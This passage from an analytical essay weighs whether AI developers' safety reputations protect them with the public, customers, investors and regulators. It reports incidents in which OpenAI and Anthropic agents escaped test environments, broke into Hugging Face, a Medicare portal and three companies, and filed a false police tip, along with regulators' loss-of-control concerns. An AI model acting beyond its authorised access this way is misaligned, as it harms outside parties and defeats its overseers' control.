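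Anthropic's one-point gap is also imprecise, because only about 325 people rated each company. If, for illustration, 130 of Anthropic's raters came from each party and individual scores typically varied by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on the gap would be about five points. Under those assumptions, Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction, while OpenAI's is unlikely to be due to chance.

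More important, Harris asked for ratings only from people who were at least somewhat familiar with a company, which in Anthropic's case leaves out much of the country. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters that researchers at the California Institute of Technology ran with YouGov on 13–20 March, at the height of the publicity. Only 47% had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI and at least 92% for each of the five biggest technology companies. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to know the name, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with no more than a high school education.

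The Republicans who rated Anthropic were therefore an unusual group, probably better educated and more interested in technology than most. They might respect the company as a business and still think it was wrong to refuse the Pentagon. Change Research described the dispute to everyone it surveyed, including people who had never heard of Anthropic, and many of the Republicans among them may have formed an opinion on the spot based on who opposed the company.

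In ITIF's survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and 12% had heard a lot. Thirty per cent had no opinion on supply-chain-risk designations. That was perhaps reasonable, since two federal courts later disagreed about what the Pentagon had been punishing.

### Support for limits without trust in companies

People who want limits on AI do not necessarily trust the companies that propose those limits. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether an AI model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also trusted the government more, even though Trump led it and it was in an open dispute with Anthropic at the time.

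This is hard to reconcile with the 78% of Democrats who had sided with Anthropic in March, unless they supported its limits, or opposed Hegseth, without much faith in the company. The two questions also concern different decisions. A company that refuses to sell its product for surveillance restrains someone else, while one that certifies its own product as safe asks people to take its word about something that makes it money. In both cases the public seems to prefer an outside check on the people using or selling AI.

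Trust in AI companies is low however pollsters ask about it. In ITIF's survey, 14% trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI, fewer than chose an independent scientific or ethics board. When Navigator let people pick three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 21% included AI companies and 48% included independent experts. In Anthropic's own survey of Americans, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed. That result is unfavorable to Anthropic as an AI company, but it supports the company's lobbying for regulation. Most Britons also have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, although they think far worse of tobacco and gambling companies.

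Verasight also found that only 9% of respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves. Much of the public evidently shares Anthropic's support for regulation but also David Sacks's view that companies ask for it out of self-interest.

That combination is awkward for a developer hoping to earn moral capital, because in Godfrey's theory people hold even conduct they approve of against a firm they suspect of trying to win favour. Verasight asked about AI companies in general, and people may judge Anthropic's motives more kindly than the industry's. Anthropic's 15th place in the Harris ranking suggests that people who know the company do judge it more kindly.

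Confidence in government regulation depends partly on who is in office. By February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Republican support for letting the government block models might therefore weaken under a Democratic president.

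The autumn surveys described here asked about AI, regulation and the parties, but none measured Anthropic's standing with Republicans. Verasight's 9% dates from June, so it is unclear whether the September attacks on Amodei changed many Republicans' views. Half the public may not have known enough about the company to have an opinion of it. In June, 51% had heard of Claude and 90% had heard of ChatGPT, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

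### Customers

Purchases might be a better guide than polls to what a safety reputation is worth, because poll respondents don't have to act on their answers. Claude climbed the app-store rankings in early 2026, around the time of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Some of the new users probably wanted to reward Anthropic for its refusal, or to punish OpenAI for taking the Pentagon's business.

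But the dispute also gave Anthropic weeks of free publicity when more than half of voters did not know its name. A person who downloads Claude after hearing about it on the news may be curious about the product and indifferent to the dispute. App rankings cover a short period and do not show how many people kept using an app or paid for it. Separating approval from curiosity would require knowing what the new users thought of the dispute and whether they kept using Claude longer than other newcomers did.

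Even a large and lasting gain among consumers would add little to Anthropic's revenue. If a million people subscribed at $20 a month because they admired its stand, they would bring in $240 million a year, less than 0.4% of the company's annualized revenue of $65 billion as of August.

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and their clearest recorded reactions were negative. One partner dropped Claude and some customers wrote to the company with concerns, but they were responding to the government's measures. There is no sign that they disliked safety frameworks or wanted Claude to guide weapons.

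These losses are hard to see in Anthropic's overall results because its annualized revenue grew about ninefold between October 2025 and August 2026. The safety brand probably does not explain growth on that scale, since the company had published its first safety framework in 2023 and was already well known for its warnings by October 2025. But its models improved a great deal over the next ten months, and AI became much more useful for work such as programming.

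Events in February 2026 provide a rough test of whether customers care about a developer's reputation for safety. Within a few days, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, which should have hurt that reputation, and refused the Pentagon's terms, which should have helped it. Its revenue grew rapidly throughout. The simpler explanation is that most business customers were buying a capable model and paid little attention to either event, though the two effects might have cancelled out.

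Product quality and safety overlap, which makes the brand's contribution hard to isolate. A bank will want a model that follows instructions, keeps data confidential and does not delete files it was asked to sort. Some of the research that Anthropic presents as safety work helps with all three. A customer may pay for that reliability without caring about human extinction, in which case the safety work helped make the sale even if the warnings contributed nothing. Another developer with an equally reliable model could presumably sell it to the same bank without ever mentioning catastrophe.

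### Investors

Investors knew that safety might cost them money, because Anthropic's share prospectus had listed political backlash as a risk. Shareholders might also find it hard to prevent another costly refusal, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board.

US securities law requires companies to disclose the important risks to an investment, and a company that has disclosed a danger is better protected if shareholders sue after it happens. Lawyers therefore tend to include anything serious that might happen and seldom say how likely it is, so a risk factor is not a forecast. The warning about political backlash deserves more weight than most because the backlash had already begun. In it, Anthropic also admits that safety branding can be a liability, though it might prefer to present it as purely an asset.

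Anthropic raised about $81 billion from investors on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The shares closed 17% higher that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that they fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

This does not show whether investors favor or oppose the safety brand. Buyers were paying for some of the fastest revenue growth any company has had, and they could not buy the growth separately from the politics. If fear of the administration lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the discount would be $17.5 billion, but nobody could detect it in a price that moves by more than that in an ordinary day's trading. Nor could anyone detect a premium that investors might pay for a company they expect to have fewer disasters.

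The Pentagon's designation still stood when Anthropic's shares went on sale, so investors with a great deal of money at stake evidently did not think that official hostility would ruin the company. But while safety advocates may admire Anthropic more for giving up revenue on principle, shareholders would prefer it to do so rarely. Mowshowitz's complaint that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices suggests that Anthropic wrote it with shareholders in mind.

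## Whether a safety reputation changed official treatment after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic had not had a serious accident when it quarreled with the Pentagon. Then, on 30 July 2026, it announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure a few days earlier. In Godfrey's theory, firms build up goodwill to protect them after incidents like these. Officials should have treated Anthropic more gently than OpenAI if its safety brand protected it, and more harshly if they held its promises against it. So far, the regulators known to have dealt with both companies have treated them almost identically.

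### Similar failures at two companies

In OpenAI's case, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that another OpenAI agent had hacked a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent obtained public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026), but Albanese did not believe that it had reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

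Anthropic made further disclosures on 9 October. It had assigned a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to an undisclosed government website when it should have stopped before sending them (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic called the impact minimal in its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

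These cases are reasonably comparable because models at both companies interfered with outside systems they should have left alone, mostly during tests, and both companies disclosed what they found. But two companies are too few to detect a small effect of reputation, and OpenAI makes safety claims too. The harm also differed. Hugging Face has customers worldwide and the Medicare portal belongs to a national government, whereas the Philadelphia police marked the false tip as spam. If officials had been somewhat harsher with OpenAI, the severity of its incidents could have explained it.

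Meta might provide a better contrast, because it refused to sign the code and has never marketed itself as cautious. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents that summer. Reports of possible formal investigations in Europe name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta may have benefited from promising less, or its incident may have been less serious.

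| Audience | What it did about OpenAI | What it did about Anthropic | How officials put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Information request in October; formal investigation possible in December or January | Same | AI "must remain under human direction" |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Investigation confirmed on 30 September; demand for documents on 14 October | Same | Potential harm to consumers |
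| Australian government | Prime minister's rebuke on 24 September; taskforce and rapid review | Not involved | "Unacceptable"; "way too long" |
| Philadelphia police | Not involved | Public rebuke in October | "Unacceptable" |

The strongest language came from the public bodies whose websites the models had interfered with. The regulators were more restrained, although they have far more power to punish.

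### Brussels before the incidents

Anthropic did not have the better reputation in Brussels when the incidents began. In May 2026, the European Commission wanted access to new models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to KFGO, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access. He described "good exchanges" with Anthropic but said it was too early to speculate about access to its model, Mythos. The Decoder described cooperation with Anthropic as more difficult.

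Anthropic also declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once the AI Office's powers began in August.

A developer may believe that being careful with a dangerous model means giving very few people access, but a regulator outside that group can see the same policy as a refusal to cooperate. OpenAI's offer gave officials what they wanted, though it may have been partly a sales effort, since the company was promoting its security tools to European governments at the time. The Commission's goodwill seems to have depended more on access than on which company had issued the more serious warnings.

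### From private briefings to formal questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their breaches before telling the public. On 31 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, a senior official acknowledged this and said the Commission would see "if we need to follow up more formally" (Foo, 2026). Another said the incidents showed how important it was for developers to monitor their systems. The officials' statements were mild and applied equally to both companies.

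The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 AI companies received questions, many of them about copyright, but fewer companies were asked about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the safety questions had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in very close dialogue with some.

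This is the best evidence that good relations could spare a developer some scrutiny. But Virkkunen did not name the companies she had left out, so we cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic benefited. She also attributed the exemption to recent dialogue, which a developer can have without a public reputation for safety.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa-AFX. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Volunteering the documents may have delayed the formal requests, but it did not prevent them.

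Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each developer had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission asked both companies the same questions, though a company with a good record might find them easier to answer.

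On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting about loss of control over AI models, according to the European Commission. Its members told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices remained inadequate. They also worried that many incidents might go unreported. In Euronews's account, they did not exempt the laboratory best known for caution from this criticism.

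Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing both companies' replies. Opening a case would begin a long procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules, which let a company respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings and see the evidence in the file. The legal credit for signing the code affects the size of a fine, so it could not have helped either company yet.

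### Whether the Act covers an escape from a laboratory

Both companies might avoid a fine whatever their reputations, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the two summer breaches happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping during a test, and it would be a stretch to say a developer has put an agent into service when the agent has broken out.

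A Commission official, by contrast, told Euronews that the Commission would not police testing as such but could enforce the Act if a model escaped and then affected the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Officials compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole life, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

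Scannell's argument fits the purpose of a research exemption, since developers need to study dangerous behaviour before they sell a model. But the exemption makes less sense once the model harms someone outside the experiment. If it still applied then, developers would have the most legal freedom when their models had the fewest safeguards. The Commission's test also has a weakness, because two developers could make the same mistake and only the one whose agent happened to hit a company with European customers would have broken the law.

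The victims' ties to Europe may affect the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU, but the Commission was still trying to find out whether either company's breaches had hit organisations based there. If none of Anthropic's three victims had much to do with Europe, Anthropic could escape a penalty that OpenAI receives. Someone who saw only the outcome might credit Anthropic's safety reputation, when the difference came from which organisations happened to be breached.

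Stanciuc writes that a case could also allege that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. A developer's safety work could matter in such a case, because investigators would look at what risks the developer had foreseen and what precautions it had taken. Good records would help a careful company even if officials had no particular opinion of its brand.

Several European campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, want the Commission to go much further. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, they ask it to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' descriptions of their own conduct, and want the EU to be able to check those descriptions.

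### Two complaints about delay

The Australian case shows that a company may get little credit for reporting itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

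It sent the email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI had sent the email. Albanese announced it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and 83 of those days had passed before OpenAI contacted the agency. (He gave the date of the breach as 18 July, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The documents released later are probably more reliable.)

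Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government about the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised it in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027.

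Anthropic was almost as slow. On 7 October it told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after its model submitted the tip and two days before the company published its report. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

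A prime minister and a city police department objected to roughly the same delay and used the same word for it. This suggests that Anthropic's stronger reputation did not make officials much more patient with it, although the two audiences are too different for a precise comparison. The Philadelphia police may have had no opinion of Anthropic before October, in which case its reputation could not have helped with them.

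In Godfrey's theory, prompt disclosure should count in a firm's favour. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, reported it without being asked and offered to brief the government, but its delay overshadowed this. If it had never searched its old records, Albanese might have had nothing to criticise. Officials may be right to condemn slow reporting, but if they give no credit for the search that uncovered the problem, other developers have less reason to look for such problems.

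### Washington and the states

The US federal government responded to the incidents at least partly through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. According to an Axios report summarized by Bot Mutiny, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands (similar to subpoenas) on 14 October for documents about safety incidents.

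The administration apparently did not use the incidents to single Anthropic out in the trade commission's inquiry, even though it had already banned Anthropic's products and called the company woke. This equal treatment is more surprising than the European Commission's. Anthropic's relations with the Commerce Department had even improved by early September, about a month after the company disclosed the three intrusions.

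Trump's opinions may have made it awkward for officials to use the incidents against Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), he has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence as a "hoax". An official who emphasized that Claude had broken into three companies would be supporting Anthropic's warnings. The memo that circulated in the White House in September attacked Dario Amodei's beliefs and connections, which avoided this problem.

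Agents that escape from tests are better evidence that AI is unpredictable than anything the Pentagon's lawyers had in March. But this evidence counts equally against OpenAI, which the Pentagon was still willing to buy from.

Congress and the states were less suited to responding to incidents of this size. No publicly known incident came close to the level of harm that counts as catastrophic under California's law or Anthropic's leaked federal bill. An intrusion that injures nobody may also fall outside California's reporting deadlines, which apply to some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm.

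A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. The case is specifically about Hugging Face, so it offers little evidence of whether a stronger reputation for safety would have protected OpenAI.

### Promises that officials did not quote

Anthropic should have been unusually exposed to a hypocrisy penalty, because it made its safety claims before the incidents and they concerned the same kind of conduct. Officials or journalists could have quoted its safety framework or its warnings about losing control of AI against it.

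The reported official reactions show little sign that a safety reputation changed how officials treated developers. The Commission's officials talked about monitoring, security and human control. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules, but did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. The police complaints that received the most coverage were about the delay and the victims' families. None of these statements accused Anthropic of failing to keep its own promises.

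The press mostly described the false tip in the same way. Anderson called it the latest example of AI models behaving in unintended ways, which placed it in an industry-wide pattern. Landymore's (2026) headline, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, was much angrier, but the anger was about a fake witness in a murder case. Headlines from Fortune, CBS News and 102.5 The Bone (*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026) also did not mention Anthropic's reputation for safety.

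OpenAI's breach may have protected Anthropic more than Anthropic's own safety reputation did. Because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure only days earlier, officials could see the incidents as a problem with frontier AI in general. If Anthropic had been the only company involved, the contrast with its promises would have been more obvious.

Anthropic's warnings could also have softened the charge of hypocrisy. The company had told the public that AI systems might act in ways their developers did not intend, and its models then did so. People may consider it careless, but they can hardly say it promised this would never happen. However, the warnings do not excuse breaking a commitment to contain a model, and they make the harm look more foreseeable.

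Equal treatment may also have resulted from opposing effects that cancelled out, if Anthropic's record made some officials trust it more and others more disappointed in it. The public statements don't rule this out, but they contain almost no sign of either reaction. A simpler explanation is that officials were responding to what the agents had done and how long the companies had taken to report it.

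The companies' promises may matter more if the European Commission opens formal investigations. Investigators could then compare each company's commitments under the code with what happened during the summer's tests, and they would have more to check for the developer that had promised more.

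## What a divided audience does to the insurance value

Two developers and a few months of official reactions are too little evidence to say what goodwill is worth to an AI company. Researchers have studied hundreds of cases in other industries and mostly find that a good record reduces what a company loses when something goes wrong. But they usually average over everyone who judges the firm, so their findings are less useful to a company that one government admires and another resents.

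### Share prices after bad news

Four years after publishing his theory, Godfrey tested it with two colleagues. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. It used an event study, which compares how far a share price moves around the date of some news with how far it would otherwise be expected to move. Good works that served society at large gave companies an "insurance-like" benefit, but those that served customers, suppliers and other trading partners did not.

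Godfrey's theory had predicted this distinction, which is awkward for AI developers. Refusing to sell a model for mass surveillance is closer to the kind of good work that gave protection, but it is also what most annoyed the Pentagon.

Minor and Morgan, in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, found evidence of similar protection in the share prices of large US companies after product recalls. Flammer (2013) found that investors reacted less to environmental harm when the company had a strong environmental record, but that over time they punished harm more and rewarded green initiatives less. She attributes this change to growing pressure on companies to behave responsibly. If AI follows the same path, developers will get less credit for safety frameworks as these become normal, and will be punished more for failures.

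But share prices reflect only what investors expect, and investors may expect a well-run company to recover quickly whatever officials think of it. Penalties are better evidence of how lenient officials are.

### Lower sanctions for bribery

Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied US cases against companies accused of bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors make a useful test because, unlike customers, they have no reason to care about a company's products when they punish it. They also have a lot of discretion. Under their guidelines, they calculate a base fine from the details of the offence and multiply it by between 5% and 400%, depending partly on the company's character and past conduct.

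The economists Hong and Liskovich used a commercial rating that scores companies on about 60 aspects of social responsibility. In bribery cases from 1990 to 2013, each extra point was associated with a fine about $2 million lower, equal to 40% of the median sanction or 10% of the average. Highly rated companies had not bribed less or cooperated more. Companies that gave more to political campaigns did not get lower fines, so fear of powerful firms probably doesn't explain the leniency. Prosecutors also used warmer language in press releases about highly rated companies. Hong and Liskovich attribute all this to a halo effect, in which people who admire someone for one quality assume they have other good qualities.

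Good scores for community relations, products and treatment of employees best explained the lower fines, while scores for diversity, the environment and governance did not help. Americans are politically divided over diversity and the environment, as their officials now are over AI safety. This fits the idea that good conduct protects a company only when it is uncontroversial, but governance is hardly partisan, and the study did not test this idea.

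In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) revised the analysis using 131 cases. Because nearly all such cases settle, the researchers treated the sanction as the result of bargaining, in which the two sides meet halfway between what each would expect if talks failed. Suppose prosecutors would expect to collect $10 million after costs, and the company would expect to lose $16 million including its lawyers' fees. They settle at $13 million. If both expectations fall by $4 million because a jury would probably like the company, they settle at $9 million. A good reputation can therefore lower the sanction even if it doesn't impress the prosecutors.

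In a simple comparison, each extra rating point went with sanctions that were 30%, or $6.6 million, lower. But admired companies might have committed milder offences in ways that the case files do not reveal. To address this, the study used the length of the legal code in each company's home state, adjusted for population. Companies in states with longer codes tend to have better ratings, but the length of the code should hardly affect how badly a subsidiary's employees behave in China. When the study used only the differences in ratings that the legal codes predicted, the reduction per point rose to 65%, or $14.3 million.

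That figure is too high even if the method is sound. The authors estimated the effect on the logarithm of the sanction and read the coefficient of −0.65 as a 65% reduction, an approximation that works only for small coefficients. Since e<sup>−0.65</sup> is about 0.52, the reduction is about 48%, or $10.5 million of the average $22 million sanction. The same correction lowers the simple estimate from 30% to 26%. The increase from $2 million in the first version also partly reflects a change of unit, because the later version defined a point as one standard deviation among companies in the same industry and year.

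One weakness of the method is that companies in heavily regulated states may employ better compliance lawyers, who could negotiate lower sanctions whatever the company's reputation. Even so, a reduction of a quarter to a half is substantial, and it came from officials whose job was to punish the company.

### Donations and oil spills

The protection may also make companies careless. *Winning us with trifles* (Luo, Kaul and Seo, 2018) found that US oil companies that gave more to charity later spilled more oil, and that the link was stronger for spills the companies could control. According to the Carlson School of Management (*Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*), each $100,000 in donations was associated with between $160,000 and $1.9 million in spill damage the following year. The school also reports that spills hurt donors' share prices less.

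Two explanations are possible. Companies that expect trouble may buy more protection (adverse selection), as a driver who plans to speed might buy better car insurance. Or companies that feel protected may take less care (moral hazard), as Brammer and Pavelin feared. In either case, an official should not assume that a generous company is a safe one.

The comparison with AI is limited because a donation to a museum does nothing to prevent an oil spill, whereas testing a model before release or keeping it off the live internet during an evaluation can prevent an accident. Safety branding most resembles the oil companies' charity when it consists of warnings and policy positions, which do not make any particular model safer.

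A good record can also make bad news more likely to be reported. Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee (2012), in *No News Is Good News*, found that newspapers were more likely to report an oil spill if the company had a very good or very bad environmental record than if its record was middling.

### The price of taking a side

Almost nobody objects when a company pays for a hospital ward, but taking one side of a partisan issue can offend people on the other side. *How Corporate Activism Affects Firm Value* (Bhagwat, Warren et al., 2020) studied companies that publicly took such positions. Its data cover 293 such acts by 149 US companies between 2011 and 2016, according to *The price of taking a stance* (Ober, 2020). More than 1,400 people rated how liberal or conservative each act was, and the study compared these ratings with the politics of the company's customers, its employees' campaign donations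 and the party balance in its home state's legislature.

When an act clashed with the politics of these groups, the company's shares fell 2.45% over five days, relative to the return expected from the market's movements. They rose 0.71% when it matched. Bhagwat and colleagues found that sales growth rose by 8% in the next quarter and 12% over the next year when all three groups agreed with the company. Ober reports a 4% decline when all three disagreed.

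Anthropic's audiences are mixed. The University of Oregon's *Study shows corporate activism can help, or hurt, the bottom line* reports that companies that matched two of the three groups, including customers, had higher cash flow and no change in their share price. This offers limited reassurance to a developer with satisfied customers and a committed staff, because the researchers measured a company's political environment by its state legislature. For Anthropic, that method would count California's legislature, which shares much of its outlook, but miss a hostile president.

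Lawmakers can punish a company without waiting for an accident. When Delta Air Lines ended a discount for members of the National Rifle Association, Georgia's legislators took away a tax break worth $40 million, though the dispute had nothing to do with Delta's planes.

Investors disliked a political stand more if the company acted rather than just talked, if the chief executive announced it, if the reasons were purely moral, and if no other company joined in. Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms comes close to meeting all four conditions, but his reasons were not purely moral, because he also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Support from other companies is especially useful against officials, who are much more willing to punish one firm than a whole industry. None of Anthropic's main rivals joined it, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours.

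*Should Your Brand Pick a Side* (Hydock, Paharia and Blair, 2021) found that taking a stand is riskier for a large brand than for a small one. In the experiments, customers who disagreed with a brand's stand were about twice as likely to leave as non-customers who agreed with it were to join. Suppose the public is evenly divided and a brand has a share *m* of the market. Its losses are proportional to 2*m* and its gains to 1 − *m*, so the two are equal when *m* is one third. A brand with a smaller share will tend to gain customers, and one with a larger share will tend to lose them.

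This is some comfort to a developer that half the public has never heard of. It does not help with the Pentagon, a single buyer that either stays or leaves. The same stand becomes riskier as a developer's market share grows, because the developer has more customers to offend.

Disclosure can become partisan too, as the backlash against ESG investing (which takes account of companies' environmental, social and governance records) has shown. According to IESE, a business school, the most liberal US lawmaker was about three times as likely as the most conservative to vote for environmental and social disclosure rules. Ideology predicted lawmakers' behaviour better than campaign contributions or public sentiment did. The broad public support for AI safety rules may therefore do little to win over a politician who sees them as the other side's cause.

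### Goodwill among people who disagree

None of this shows directly whether a good record still protects a company after an accident if the person judging it dislikes what the record stands for. *CSR as a buffer or backfire in brand transgressions* (2025) offers the closest evidence, from five experiments on how consumers judge companies that had plainly behaved unethically. People who felt attached to the brand took its good works as proof of its morality and judged it less harshly. Others saw the good works as hypocritical and judged the company more harshly because of them.

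The same record therefore had opposite effects on different people, which is the best available reason to think that goodwill can hurt a company with some audiences. But shoppers who lack attachment to a brand may react differently from a politically hostile defence secretary. The participants also had little doubt about who was at fault. In another experiment, *Falling from Grace or Cushioning the Blow* (2025), the brand's responsibility for a scandal was unclear, and people thought better of the brand afterwards if its earlier record was strong. Responsibility for AI incidents is often unclear at first too, because the developer, the customer and the model's own behaviour may all have contributed.

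Conservatives may also judge companies less harshly in general. *Justified by ideology* (Jasinenko, Christandl and Meynhardt, 2020) attributes conservatives' milder view of irresponsible companies to a stronger belief that the market system is fair. A Republican official who finds safety branding irritating might therefore be less upset than a Democrat by an ordinary corporate accident.

Press coverage reflects some of these differences. *The Ideological Imperative* (Dewan, Simons and Wernicke, 2024) found that from 2002 to 2011, conservative US newspapers covered socially responsible companies less positively than other papers did. *Fit to Print*, a study of companies' political stands, found that an outlet's politics affected which stands it covered but not how favourably it described them. The results may differ because social responsibility includes charity and staff benefits, which are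 not the same as partisan stands. Either way, conservative readers would probably see less to admire in a company like Anthropic before anything had gone wrong.

Europeans are divided as well. In a Dutch survey of 1,863 people, reported in *Advocating for good*, respondents who were less conservative and trusted political institutions more had a better opinion of companies that take political stands. EU officials give credit for safety commitments because of the AI Act, so a change in European politics could affect how generously officials use their discretion under it.

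### Two audiences in one sum

A simple model can combine the protection a brand gives with the harm it does. For each audience, let *p* be the chance of an incident in a year and *L* the loss that the audience can then impose. Let *d* be the share of that loss that goodwill removes, which is negative if the brand makes people blame the company more. Let *s* be the standing cost, which is what the audience makes the company pay for its safety branding when no incident has happened. It is negative if the audience pays extra for the brand. Finally, *c* is what the company spends on keeping its commitments. The value of the brand is

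*V* = Σ (*p* · *L* · *d* − *s*) − *c*,

where the sum covers all the audiences. The figures below are invented, although a *d* of 0.4 for the friendly audience lies between the corrected estimates for bribery cases.

| | Friendly audience | Hostile audience |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident, *p* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss it can impose, *L* | 100 | 100 |
| Share that goodwill removes, *d* | 0.4 | −0.2 |
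| Expected protection, *p* · *L* · *d* | 4 | −2 |
| Standing cost, *s* | 0 | 3 |
| Value of the brand | 4 | −5 |

With one friendly and one hostile audience, the brand is worth 4 − 5 = −1 before subtracting *c*, the cost of the commitments, so the company loses money even if the commitments are free. With free commitments, it would break even if the standing cost were 2, because the friendly audience's 4 would then equal the extra blame plus the standing cost. If both audiences were friendly, the brand would be worth 8 before *c*, and the company could spend anything less than that on its commitments and still come out ahead.

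The brand could still be worth having despite its negative total, just as people insure their houses to avoid ruin even though they lose money on average. In a year with an incident, the company loses 200 without the brand and 183 with it: 60 to the friendly audience, 120 to the hostile one and 3 in standing cost. A cautious company might accept an average loss for that improvement. But unlike house insurance, the brand makes part of the damage worse, raising the hostile audience's punishment from 100 to 120. If that audience is the one that could ruin the company, the brand increases the risk of ruin.

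The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but the oil companies' behaviour gives reason to doubt this. If real safety work reduced the chance of an incident from 10% to 8%, the company's expected loss with the brand would be 0.08 × 180 + 3 = 17.4, compared with 20 for a company that did nothing. The brand and the work behind it would then be worth 2.6 before costs. If the company instead became careless and the chance rose to 12%, they would be worth −4.6. In this example, the commitments' effect on accidents matters more than a modest change in what anyone thinks of them.

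### Who can punish what

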